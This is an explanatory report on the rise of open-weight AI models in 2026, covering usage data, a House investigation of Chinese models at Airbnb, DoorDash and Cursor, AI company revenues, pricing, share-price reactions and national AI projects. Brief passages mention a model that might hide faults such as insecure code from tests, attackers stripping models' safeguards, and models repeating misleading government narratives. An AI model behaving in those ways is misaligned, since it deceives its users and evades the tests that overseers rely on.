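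The leading Chinese model family also depends on whether use is measured in downloads or tokens. Qwen dominates downloads on Hugging Face, but OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December 2026 had no Qwen model in the top ten. Model size may explain the difference. In Lambert and Brand's figures, Qwen had 44% of downloads among models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which people can often run on their own computers. DeepSeek had 47% among models with more than 250 billion, which most people can use only by paying a host. A service like OpenRouter therefore records a much larger share of DeepSeek's use than of Qwen's.

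Token counts give a lot of weight to agents, because an agent usually resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at each step. In October the average agent request contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's, so one agent request counted as much as about 25 requests from people. In November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. OpenRouter identifies agents by how an account behaves, such as how often it uses software tools, so a person may be closely supervising some of these "agents".

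Price matters much more to somebody running an agent than to somebody asking a few questions. According to 爱范儿, DeepSeek's most popular model cost about $0.02 per million tokens on OpenRouter, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.59. A developer might give hundreds of routine steps to DeepSeek and use Claude only for the few difficult ones. DeepSeek would then look dominant in a token count, even if the developer considered Claude indispensable. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of customer spending on OpenRouter.

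OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because the service appeals to developers who want to compare models and switch between them. In November, 84% of tokens went to models less than three months old. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens fell to 17% in March, when MiniMax overtook it, and reached 65% in November. A company with a long contract and a tested product would probably change models less often.

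Frequent switching between models makes weekly rankings unstable. One DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global. In the week to 7 December, its traffic was down 28% and Tencent's Hy4 flash was down 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 was up 46%. The rise of open-weight models over the whole year is much too large to be explained by such fluctuations, but their exact share in any one week means little.

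Kitson (2026) reports the same trend at a second service, Vercel, in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Vercel recorded its first open-weight majority in August 2026, which makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to OpenRouter. But both companies serve software developers who buy models through an intermediary, so Vercel's figures don't show what everyone else uses.

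### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers provide evidence about another group of users, researchers, and cover both open and closed models. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. A matching name doesn't show that the researchers used the model. "Gemini" may refer to the constellation, "solar" usually refers to energy, and an article that does mention the right model may only be describing someone else's work.

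Dunivin therefore trained small language models to sort the passages. The first checked whether an ambiguous name really referred to an AI model, and the second checked whether the authors had used that model in their research. A third removed disclosures that authors had used AI for routine tasks such as editing the manuscript. To produce enough training examples, Dunivin labelled some passages by hand, confirmed that a DeepSeek model could reproduce those labels, and had it label 1,500 more for each of the first two tasks. The second model's labels matched DeepSeek's on 89% of passages that were not in its training data.

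The result was 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model. About 60% of them used models from more than one family, often to compare them. A researcher testing ten models will naturally include some open ones, so these papers say little about which models researchers prefer. The other 40% used a single family, so they are better evidence of what researchers choose when they need only one model.

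In 2026, 44.0% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen appeared in 22.0%, half of the open-weight total. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. DeepSeek had 3.0% and Mistral had 0.8%. OpenAI's newer gpt-oss had 0.7%, but papers take months to write and publish, so its share may still grow.

Valuing openness may not be why scientists are turning to open models. Dunivin tested this explanation by comparing papers according to the first and last authors' links to China. The estimates below are for 2026 and adjust for differences between research fields. The closed-model figures are 100% minus the other two columns.

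| Authors | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one with a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Researchers at Chinese institutions used open-weight models much more than researchers elsewhere, but Chinese models account for the whole difference. They chose Llama, Mistral and other foreign open models slightly less often, which suggests that the difference doesn't come from a stronger preference for openness. Dunivin concludes that researchers choose particular models for reasons such as price, performance, language and access, and that the models they want often happen to be open.

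This is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence about any one scientist's motives. Someone in Germany who insisted on open weights might have switched from Llama to Qwen because Qwen had become better, and the data couldn't distinguish them from someone who didn't care about openness. Use of Chinese open models also grew among authors with no observed link to China, from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2%. Dunivin acknowledges that the study can't identify motives or separate the effects of price, language and access. Access may matter a great deal if researchers in China have trouble using American closed services.

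Missing data is a bigger problem. Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. The true difference between the groups would be larger than the table suggests if most of the other papers came from China, and smaller if most came from elsewhere. The papers with known countries also had a lower open-weight share, 35.8% in 2026. Dunivin's overall shares for each model family don't depend on authors' countries, so they are more reliable than the comparison by country.

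### What the House investigation found

Companies do not have to disclose which models they use, and they may have reasons not to. In April 2026, two US House committees sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, asking about their use of Chinese models and why they chose them, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). In July, the committees extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash.

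The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told them.

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | A customised Qwen model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. |
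| DoorDash | It has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. |
| Anysphere | It built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a base model from Moonshot. |

These examples show how much use the usual measures miss. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, so those 80,000 daily exchanges may not appear in download counts or OpenRouter traffic. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so the developers' sales figures would not include this use either. Cursor's customers were using a Chinese model under an American name, and the public found out only because an independent developer identified it.

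Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the chairs describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases show that large American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models for real work, but not what share of companies does so or how much these three use closed models for other tasks.

In their letter to DoorDash, reproduced in part in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairs accepted that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities at lower cost and with more room for customisation. Their final report, released 11 days before Amazon released Ergo, says that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance the market wants.

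The security argument starts with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) recall that a congressional committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairs think AI models could be worse, because nobody knows where a model is once people have altered it, renamed it and put it inside other products.

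DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A carrier has to send workers to its towers to remove Huawei equipment, while a company can often replace a model by changing its software and testing the result. OpenRouter's customers do this routinely. The chairs' argument about tracing models is stronger, as Composer 2 shows.

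They also warn that a Chinese model may behave differently from an American one in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. The chairs acknowledge that running the model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But it doesn't change what the model learned in training, so a model that occasionally wrote insecure code would do so on any server. This concern is hard to confirm or dismiss because tests can't detect the fault, and it justifies more caution in a power station than in a food delivery app.

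The chairs also worry about attackers, who can remove a Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Keeping Chinese models out of American companies would not stop these attackers.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs want systematic testing of Chinese open-weight models and an American programme to build competitive ones. They want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can find out where each one came from. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure.

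The bill of materials fits the evidence best, because it would solve the problem that the Cursor case revealed. An American programme would address the reason companies gave for choosing Chinese models. The proposed ban is narrow enough not to affect Airbnb's customer service, though it would create extra work for contractors that didn't know which models their suppliers used. The chairs took advice from leading American AI developers, which would gain customers if companies avoided Chinese models. Part of the chairs' evidence is classified, so outsiders can check the companies' accounts more easily than the intelligence behind the warnings.

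### How open models compare with closed ones

Hugging Face's figures can't show whether open-weight models are more popular than closed ones, because nobody can download a closed model. Qwen's lead there is only over other open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek. Sources that cover both kinds report quite different results.

| What was counted | Period | Open-weight share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
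| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | OpenRouter |
| Tokens on Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | Kitson |
| Papers that used one model family | January to June 2026 | 44% | Dunivin |
| Choices of model family in papers that used several | January to June 2026 | 59% | Dunivin |

The highest figure comes from OpenRouter, whose users are the group most likely to choose a model for its price. It excludes ChatGPT and the access that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell directly. In the last full week of November, OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens, about 195 trillion with open-weight models and 55 trillion with closed ones. Closed models would equal open-weight models in total use if, outside OpenRouter, they handled 140 trillion more tokens a week than open-weight models did.

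That is quite possible, but the data also omit private use of open weights, such as Airbnb's, which could be large. Closed models probably still have more users, especially among people who just use a chatbot, but open-weight models may already process more of the tokens that developers buy through intermediaries.

Dunivin's study avoids part of this problem, since scientists usually name their model regardless of where they ran it. In 2023, OpenAI's closed GPT models appeared in 80.9% of papers that used a single model family. By 2026 their share had fallen to 44.2%, still slightly more than all the open-weight families combined. Google's Gemini had 6.2% and Claude had 4.0%.

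## Who made money from open and closed models?

Companies that sell closed models earn far more than AI developers that publish their weights, even though software developers on services such as OpenRouter now send most of their tokens to open models. Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, according to the updated share prospectus described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it took in more in two days than the open-model developers Z.ai and MiniMax together did in the first half of the year.

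### Revenue and valuations

Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. The company went public in November 2026, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). By 4 December its shares were 45% above the offer price, implying a valuation of about $2.2 trillion.

OpenAI's revenue for July to September was about $10 billion, according to remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, covered in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). More recent figures are run rates, which extend the revenue of a short period, such as a month, to a full year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from a leak to the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI's run rate was about $50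 billion at the end of November. It had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's target.

Most of the Chinese figures below come from LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a September article about Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong. Moonshot's run rate comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*.

| Company | Revenue | Annual run rate | Source |
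|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion, July to September 2026 | $68 billion at that quarter's pace | Nolan |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion, July to September 2026 | About $50 billion, November | Blake; Forlini |
| Z.ai | About $142 million, January to June 2026 | $1.6 billion, August | LatePost |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June 2026 | Over $800 million, August | LatePost |
| DeepSeek | About $71 million, January to July 2026 | – | LatePost |
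| Moonshot | – | $300 million, June | Stanciuc |

Alibaba doesn't fit this comparison because it sells Qwen together with storage, databases and ordinary computing. Its total cloud revenue would not show how much Qwen brings in.

The Chinese run rates need some caution. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of the year was equivalent to about $284 million a year, but its August run rate was more than five times that. Either its sales rose steeply over the summer or it uses a generous definition of run rate. LatePost points out that ARR can mean recurring revenue, such as subscriptions, or all recent revenue multiplied up to a year, and that Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean.

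Publishing weights has brought Chinese developers much more money from investors than from customers. Investors are paying for what they expect these companies to earn later. In early September, Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, while DeepSeek was worth around $74 billion and Z.ai $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). DeepSeek's valuation was about 600 times its annualized revenue for January to July. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about 22 times its revenue, calculated the same way.

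Neither of the American companies made an operating profit in the third quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million after making $974 million in the previous quarter. It blamed mainly the high price of compute bought on short contracts, but also $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, which was more than its revenue. It was also struggling to raise $20 billion, even after cutting its target valuation to a reported $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls that valuation figure unverified.

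### How to earn from a free model

The most direct way to make money from an open model is to sell access to it. Many customers don't want to run a huge model themselves, so they pay the developer for a subscription or an API. Moonshot earns money from paid plans for its Kimi chatbot and from licensing models to businesses, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). A developer can also keep a better version closed and charge for that, as Alibaba and Meta do. Companies also use free models to help sell cloud services (Alibaba and Amazon), chips (Nvidia) and advertising (Meta). Meinhardt and colleagues concluded in late 2025 that it was uncertain whether these strategies would work in the long run.

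Selling access is difficult because anyone with enough chips can sell it too. A developer has to recover the cost of training, while an independent host does not:

*developer's break-even price = cost of serving a million tokens + (training cost ÷ number of millions of tokens sold)*

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training and sells 600 trillion tokens. Training then adds $0.50 to the cost of each million tokens. If serving a million tokens costs $1, the developer must charge $1.50 to break even. A host with the same serving costs could charge $1.20 and make a profit. A host with cheaper electricity or better chips could charge even less. Because of US export controls, an American host will probably have better chips than a Chinese developer.

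Developers can ask hosts for a share of their revenue. By September Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and a Tencent news headline linked from the LatePost article put its request at 30%. In the invented example, a host that gave up 30% of its revenue would need to charge at least $1.43 per million tokens to cover its costs, only slightly less than the developer. At that price, the developer would receive $0.43 per million tokens without running any chips. But a host has no reason to pay for weights it can use for free, so the developer needs a licence that requires payment or something extra to offer, such as early access to the next model. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires larger hosts to pay.

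Moonshot has another reason to want such deals. After it launched Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. A software company can usually serve one more customer at almost no cost, but each new customer of an AI company requires more compute.

### What a million tokens costs

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank, lists the prices of leading models in July 2026. Companies charge separately for the text a customer sends (input) and the text the model writes (output). In the sample job below, a hospital sends one million tokens of doctors' notes and gets back 100,000 tokens of summaries. The last column shows the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

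| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sample job | Full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $15.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $8.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $7.50 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $4.50 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $2.60 | $640 |
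| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.84 | $712 |

For the hospital's job, GLM-5.2 costs about an eighth as much as Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the full set of tests cost only 29% less because K3 wrote about 130 million tokens, twice as many as the median model. K3 was also the slowest of the six. xAI's closed Grok 4.5 was cheaper than K3 on every measure, so open weights don't guarantee the lowest price.

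These prices have already changed. In September OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day and cut prices by up to 50%, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported.

### Share prices after R1 and K3

If investors thought free weights would ruin the closed laboratories, share prices should have reflected this when strong open models appeared. Taboga compared what happened to share prices when two such models came out: DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. He measured how far closing prices moved from 24 to 27 January for R1, which investors reacted to several days after its release, and from 15 to 17 July for K3.

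| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large American companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100, mostly technology companies | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX, chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Z.ai | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the largest losses. Taboga attributes this difference to what investors learned about costs from each model. R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported a very low training cost, so investors lowered their estimates of how many chips AI would need. Kimi K3's price was much closer to those of its American rivals, so investors learned little from it about demand for chips, but they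 did learn that one more company could supply a model of that quality.

K3's release was worst for companies selling similar models, such as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open models, but they have large businesses in shopping, games, phones or cloud computing, and none of them lost much. Futures contracts on the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public, fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively.

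Event studies usually estimate how much a share price would have moved with the market anyway and attribute only the rest to the event. Taboga did not make that adjustment, and he calls his figures descriptive, not causal. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. These events could have made K3's effect look larger or smaller than it was. Even a crude adjustment, comparing Nvidia with the chip index, changes the result. Nvidia fell 7.9 percentage points more than the index after R1 but 1.2 points less after K3.

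Taboga also used judgement in choosing the dates, taking the windows from market commentary written after the falls. The futures on OpenAI and Anthropic traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers and sellers may set the price. The two episodes are also hard to compare because investors could not trade shares in Z.ai or MiniMax in January 2025, and both might also have fallen steeply after R1. K3 probably caused a good part of the July 2026 losses, given their size, but two episodes can't establish a general rule about who suffers from open models.

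### Why customers keep paying for closed models

Taboga argues that customers buy a service and that the weights are only one part of it. A company that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has connected it to its own code, decided what it may access and trained its staff to use it. If the company switches to another model, it has to redo and retest much of this work. *Anthropic* (2026), by the investment research firm PitchBook, makes the same argument. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, whereas switching costs last.

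Many customers also want a supplier they can hold responsible. Banks, hospitals and government offices need a company that will document how it handles their data, promise to keep the service running, and compensate them if something goes wrong. Someone who downloads a model's weights from a website gets none of these commitments.

Some evidence suggests that customers will pay extra for closed models. A study that Taboga cites found that between May and September 2025 closed models handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. But within a year, open models had taken most of OpenRouter's traffic. Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so a customer such as a bank may behave differently.

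The argument about responsible suppliers is weaker than the one about switching costs, because a company other than the developer can supply the model. If Microsoft or Amazon hosts Moonshot's Kimi, a hospital can sign a contract with a company it already buys from. Moonshot's talks with the American cloud companies would bring it closer to the customers that Taboga thinks closed laboratories can keep.

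### Chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia's sales have grown since January 2025, when fears that cheaper models would reduce demand for its chips drove down its shares. By Taboga's figures, the company took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Cheaper models led people to use many more tokens, and agents need far more tokens for each task. If the price of a token halves and people use three times as many, total spending rises by half.

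Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open or closed models. The big cloud companies can earn money by renting computers to closed laboratories, hosting open models and owning shares in the laboratories. Amazon owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

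The owners of compute therefore depend on the closed laboratories' success. When news of OpenAI's flat revenue came out on 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 12%. Part of the fall may have been due to a difficult Senate hearing that Nvidia's chief executive had faced the day before. Still, a customer who moves from Claude to an open model at one-tenth the price also spends less on the chips that run it, unless they use the model much more because of the saving.

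Taboga compares this with open-source software in the 1990s. Free web servers helped the commercial internet grow, which increased demand for databases and later for cloud computing, and Microsoft went from fighting the free operating system Linux to selling it on its cloud. Companies whose main product had a free substitute could still lose heavily. He also notes that the comparison is imperfect. Volunteers can keep a web server up to date, but training a strong model such as Kimi takes a lot of capital, which they can't easily raise, and companies publish models for strategic reasons.

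### Did free weights take income from closed laboratories?

Open models took some revenue from companies selling closed ones. Lindy stopped paying Anthropic, and Airbnb might have bought more from an American laboratory without Qwen. Anthropic's customers have also complained about their bills. The technology executive Matt Rogers told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The danger is greater for a company with a few big buyers, and *Anthropic招股书曝光* (吕, 2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

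Anthropic's prospectus contains the closest thing to a measurement of how much open models reduced closed-model revenue. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. But some customers bought more because prices fell, and Anthropic may have cut prices to compete with OpenAI, Google or Meta's cheap closed service. The figure also excludes customers who switched to an open model without asking for a discount.

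Competition between closed laboratories may explain much of the recent slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources partly blamed OpenAI's flat autumn on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, while Google's newest model was gaining users.

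Closed models' revenue and use both grew while open models spread. On OpenRouter, weekly use of the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, nearly 40 times as many, although their share fell from 64% to 23%. The market for paid models therefore didn't shrink as free ones spread, but it might have grown faster without them.

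If the four companies had kept their 64% share, they would have handled 37 trillion tokens a week in July, 24 trillion more than they did. Not all of those tokens were lost sales, since developers ran many of them only because they were cheap. Some would have gone to closed models at a higher price, but nobody knows how many. The House chairs' proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would provide a rough test, because researchers could see whether contractors then spent more on closed models, switched to American open ones or used less AI.

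## What have governments and armed forces gained from open weights?

A government that downloads a free model pays the developer nothing, so its gains don't appear in any company's revenue. It may get a model that works in its people's languages, runs on machines it controls and keeps running if a foreign supplier cuts off access. Armed forces want much the same things, often for classified networks with no internet connection.

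### National models built on foreign weights

The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) argues that having AI that suits local needs and stays available matters more to the region than who builds the best model. Singapore has been working on this since 2023 with SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia. The model is part of a S$70 million national programme, according to Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025). The project's paper, *SEA-LION*, describes two editions of the third version, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Google's open-weight Gemma. In November 2025 AI Singapore, which runs the project, released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen.

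Singapore avoided most of the training by building its model on Alibaba's Qwen. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba then added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3% of that amount, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the tests. The resulting model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on a leaderboard for the region's languages.

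According to Global Times' *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Llama had performed poorly in Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba, which had a product to promote, gave that explanation for the switch, but AI Singapore later used a newer Qwen model for its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI service that would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips could break American export rules. The deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the day after the announcement, and the trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company. The announcement shows that a national service was planned, but not that one was working. Malaysia could download DeepSeek's weights without anyone's permission, but it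 still needed chips to run them.

African developers choose models mostly on cost, access and fit, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article. Sunbird AI in Uganda built Sunflower, a multilingual model, on Qwen 3 but used Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run. They also fit on phones and can be trained to handle speech, which helps people who can't read. Munga concludes that developers who use Qwen are choosing a product, not siding with China, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

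*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) draws on an index of 50 language-model projects backed by governments outside the United States and China. Chavez co-wrote the index for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Of the 40 projects whose developers disclosed their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 started from an open-weight model and four did both. Some used several base models, making 36 uses in total, and the five families below account for 35 of them.

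| Base model | Developer | Uses in government-backed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

American models led among national projects even after Qwen had passed Llama in total downloads. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all have models based on Llama. But Qwen was gaining, with one new national project in each quarter of 2025: two in Thailand, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Uganda. The figures stop at the end of 2025, before Meta kept its new flagship closed, so Llama's lead may not have lasted.

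### What a country still has to supply

Free weights spare a government the cost of training, but it still has to run the model, and larger models need more hardware. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the 32-billion-weight model behind Singapore's 2025 release takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good chip. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At the same compression it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Offering K3 to a whole civil service would take far more chips, and the electricity to run them.

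A country would also need engineers who can fine-tune the model, test it in local languages and fix the service when it fails. Even Singapore, a rich country with good universities, had help from Alibaba with training. Models also become outdated, so the country would need later versions or the money to train its own.

The Austrian Institute for International Affairs published a similar conclusion in *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), as part of its cooperation with Austria's defence ministry. Späth defines AI sovereignty as control over every layer, from chips to models, and finds it unrealistic for practically every state, however much it spends. Governments can only choose whom to depend on and try to negotiate good terms.

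This definition is stricter than most governments need. If sovereign AI means only that no foreigner can switch the system off, a country that has the weights and owns the chips already has it, at least until the chips wear out. Renting chips abroad is not enough, even if the model is open.

In June 2026, the US government's order against Anthropic took Fable 5 away from users worldwide for 19 days. Two months earlier, CNAS (2026) had argued that sovereignty should mean keeping services running in a crisis, and that American companies could often do this better than domestic suppliers. That may be true of a power cut or a cyberattack, but Anthropic's engineering could not protect foreign customers from a decision made in Washington.

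The order benefited suppliers of open weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising access without borders, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to the order, but building a model takes longer than two days, so the order can only have affected when Z.ai and the city released their models and how they advertised them.

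### Will there be new models to download?

Späth thinks most countries don't need their own frontier model because of a "rubber-band dynamic" in which closed models pull ahead, open ones catch up within months, and any country can download the open ones. Being first may matter greatly to the United States and China, but other countries need only models that are good enough. Open models lagged by four to eight months for most of 2026, which supports this view. Späth qualifies it with "for now" because closed developers are trying to stop others from copying their models' abilities.

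Open weights help those who are behind keep up only while somebody keeps publishing new models. In October 2026, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* took China's draft export controls as a sign that the government might be moving away from its long support for open models. The Wire China reported that officials had already discussed limits with Chinese companies, including a ban on public release.

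Others are less pessimistic about the draft. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so now. The draft would automatically license open-source releases. Chinese companies might also stop releasing open weights for their own reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that some had already started keeping new weights private, and expects a mixture of open and closed models.

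If the Chinese companies alone stopped publishing weights, other countries would lose their best supplier, but Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Mistral also publish weights. Several governments are also training models from scratch, including Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA. Chavez found that 43 of the 50 government-backed projects had released their weights in some form or planned to.

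A country that relies on open weights would be much worse off if every strong open developer stopped releasing models. A model five months behind the closed leaders would be 17 months behind if nobody published a better open one for a year. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated, those tasks would go from about 1.9 times to 8.5 times as long as the ones the country's model can complete. The old model would still summarise medical notes as well as before, but it would be a poor defence against attackers with newer systems.

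Späth describes what open releases have done for other countries, and CNAS warns that those countries don't control the releases, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A government can reduce this risk by saving copies of the weights and by keeping its own training data and tests, which work with any base model. Singapore could move from Llama to Qwen partly because it had its own data and tests.

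### Does the supplier's government gain influence?

The Chinese government hopes to gain influence abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning products that are hard to leave. In July 2026 President Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and promised to provide AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). The United States has similar aims. It plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

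These documents show what officials want, but it is harder to establish what they have achieved. The best-documented effect is on the models' answers. In September 2025 the US testing body CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. A ministry that runs DeepSeek on its own servers gets the same answers, because they come from the weights.

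Anyone who has a model's weights can change its answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. A government that uses the model without such changes may pass the Chinese government's version of events on to its citizens, though nobody has shown that this changes what they believe.

There is some evidence of an effect on developers' habits. Munga reports that developers have made more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. AI Singapore's newer SEA-LION uses Qwen's system for splitting text into tokens, so some of Alibaba's design choices are now part of Singapore's national model. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) go further in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, arguing that the most popular open models will determine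 which languages get good support and which cultural assumptions spread. Their data are downloads from Hugging Face, which can show that a model is popular but not that it changed anyone's assumptions. Developers can also switch models. AI Singapore moved on from Llama, and Sunbird moved on from Qwen for its newer work.

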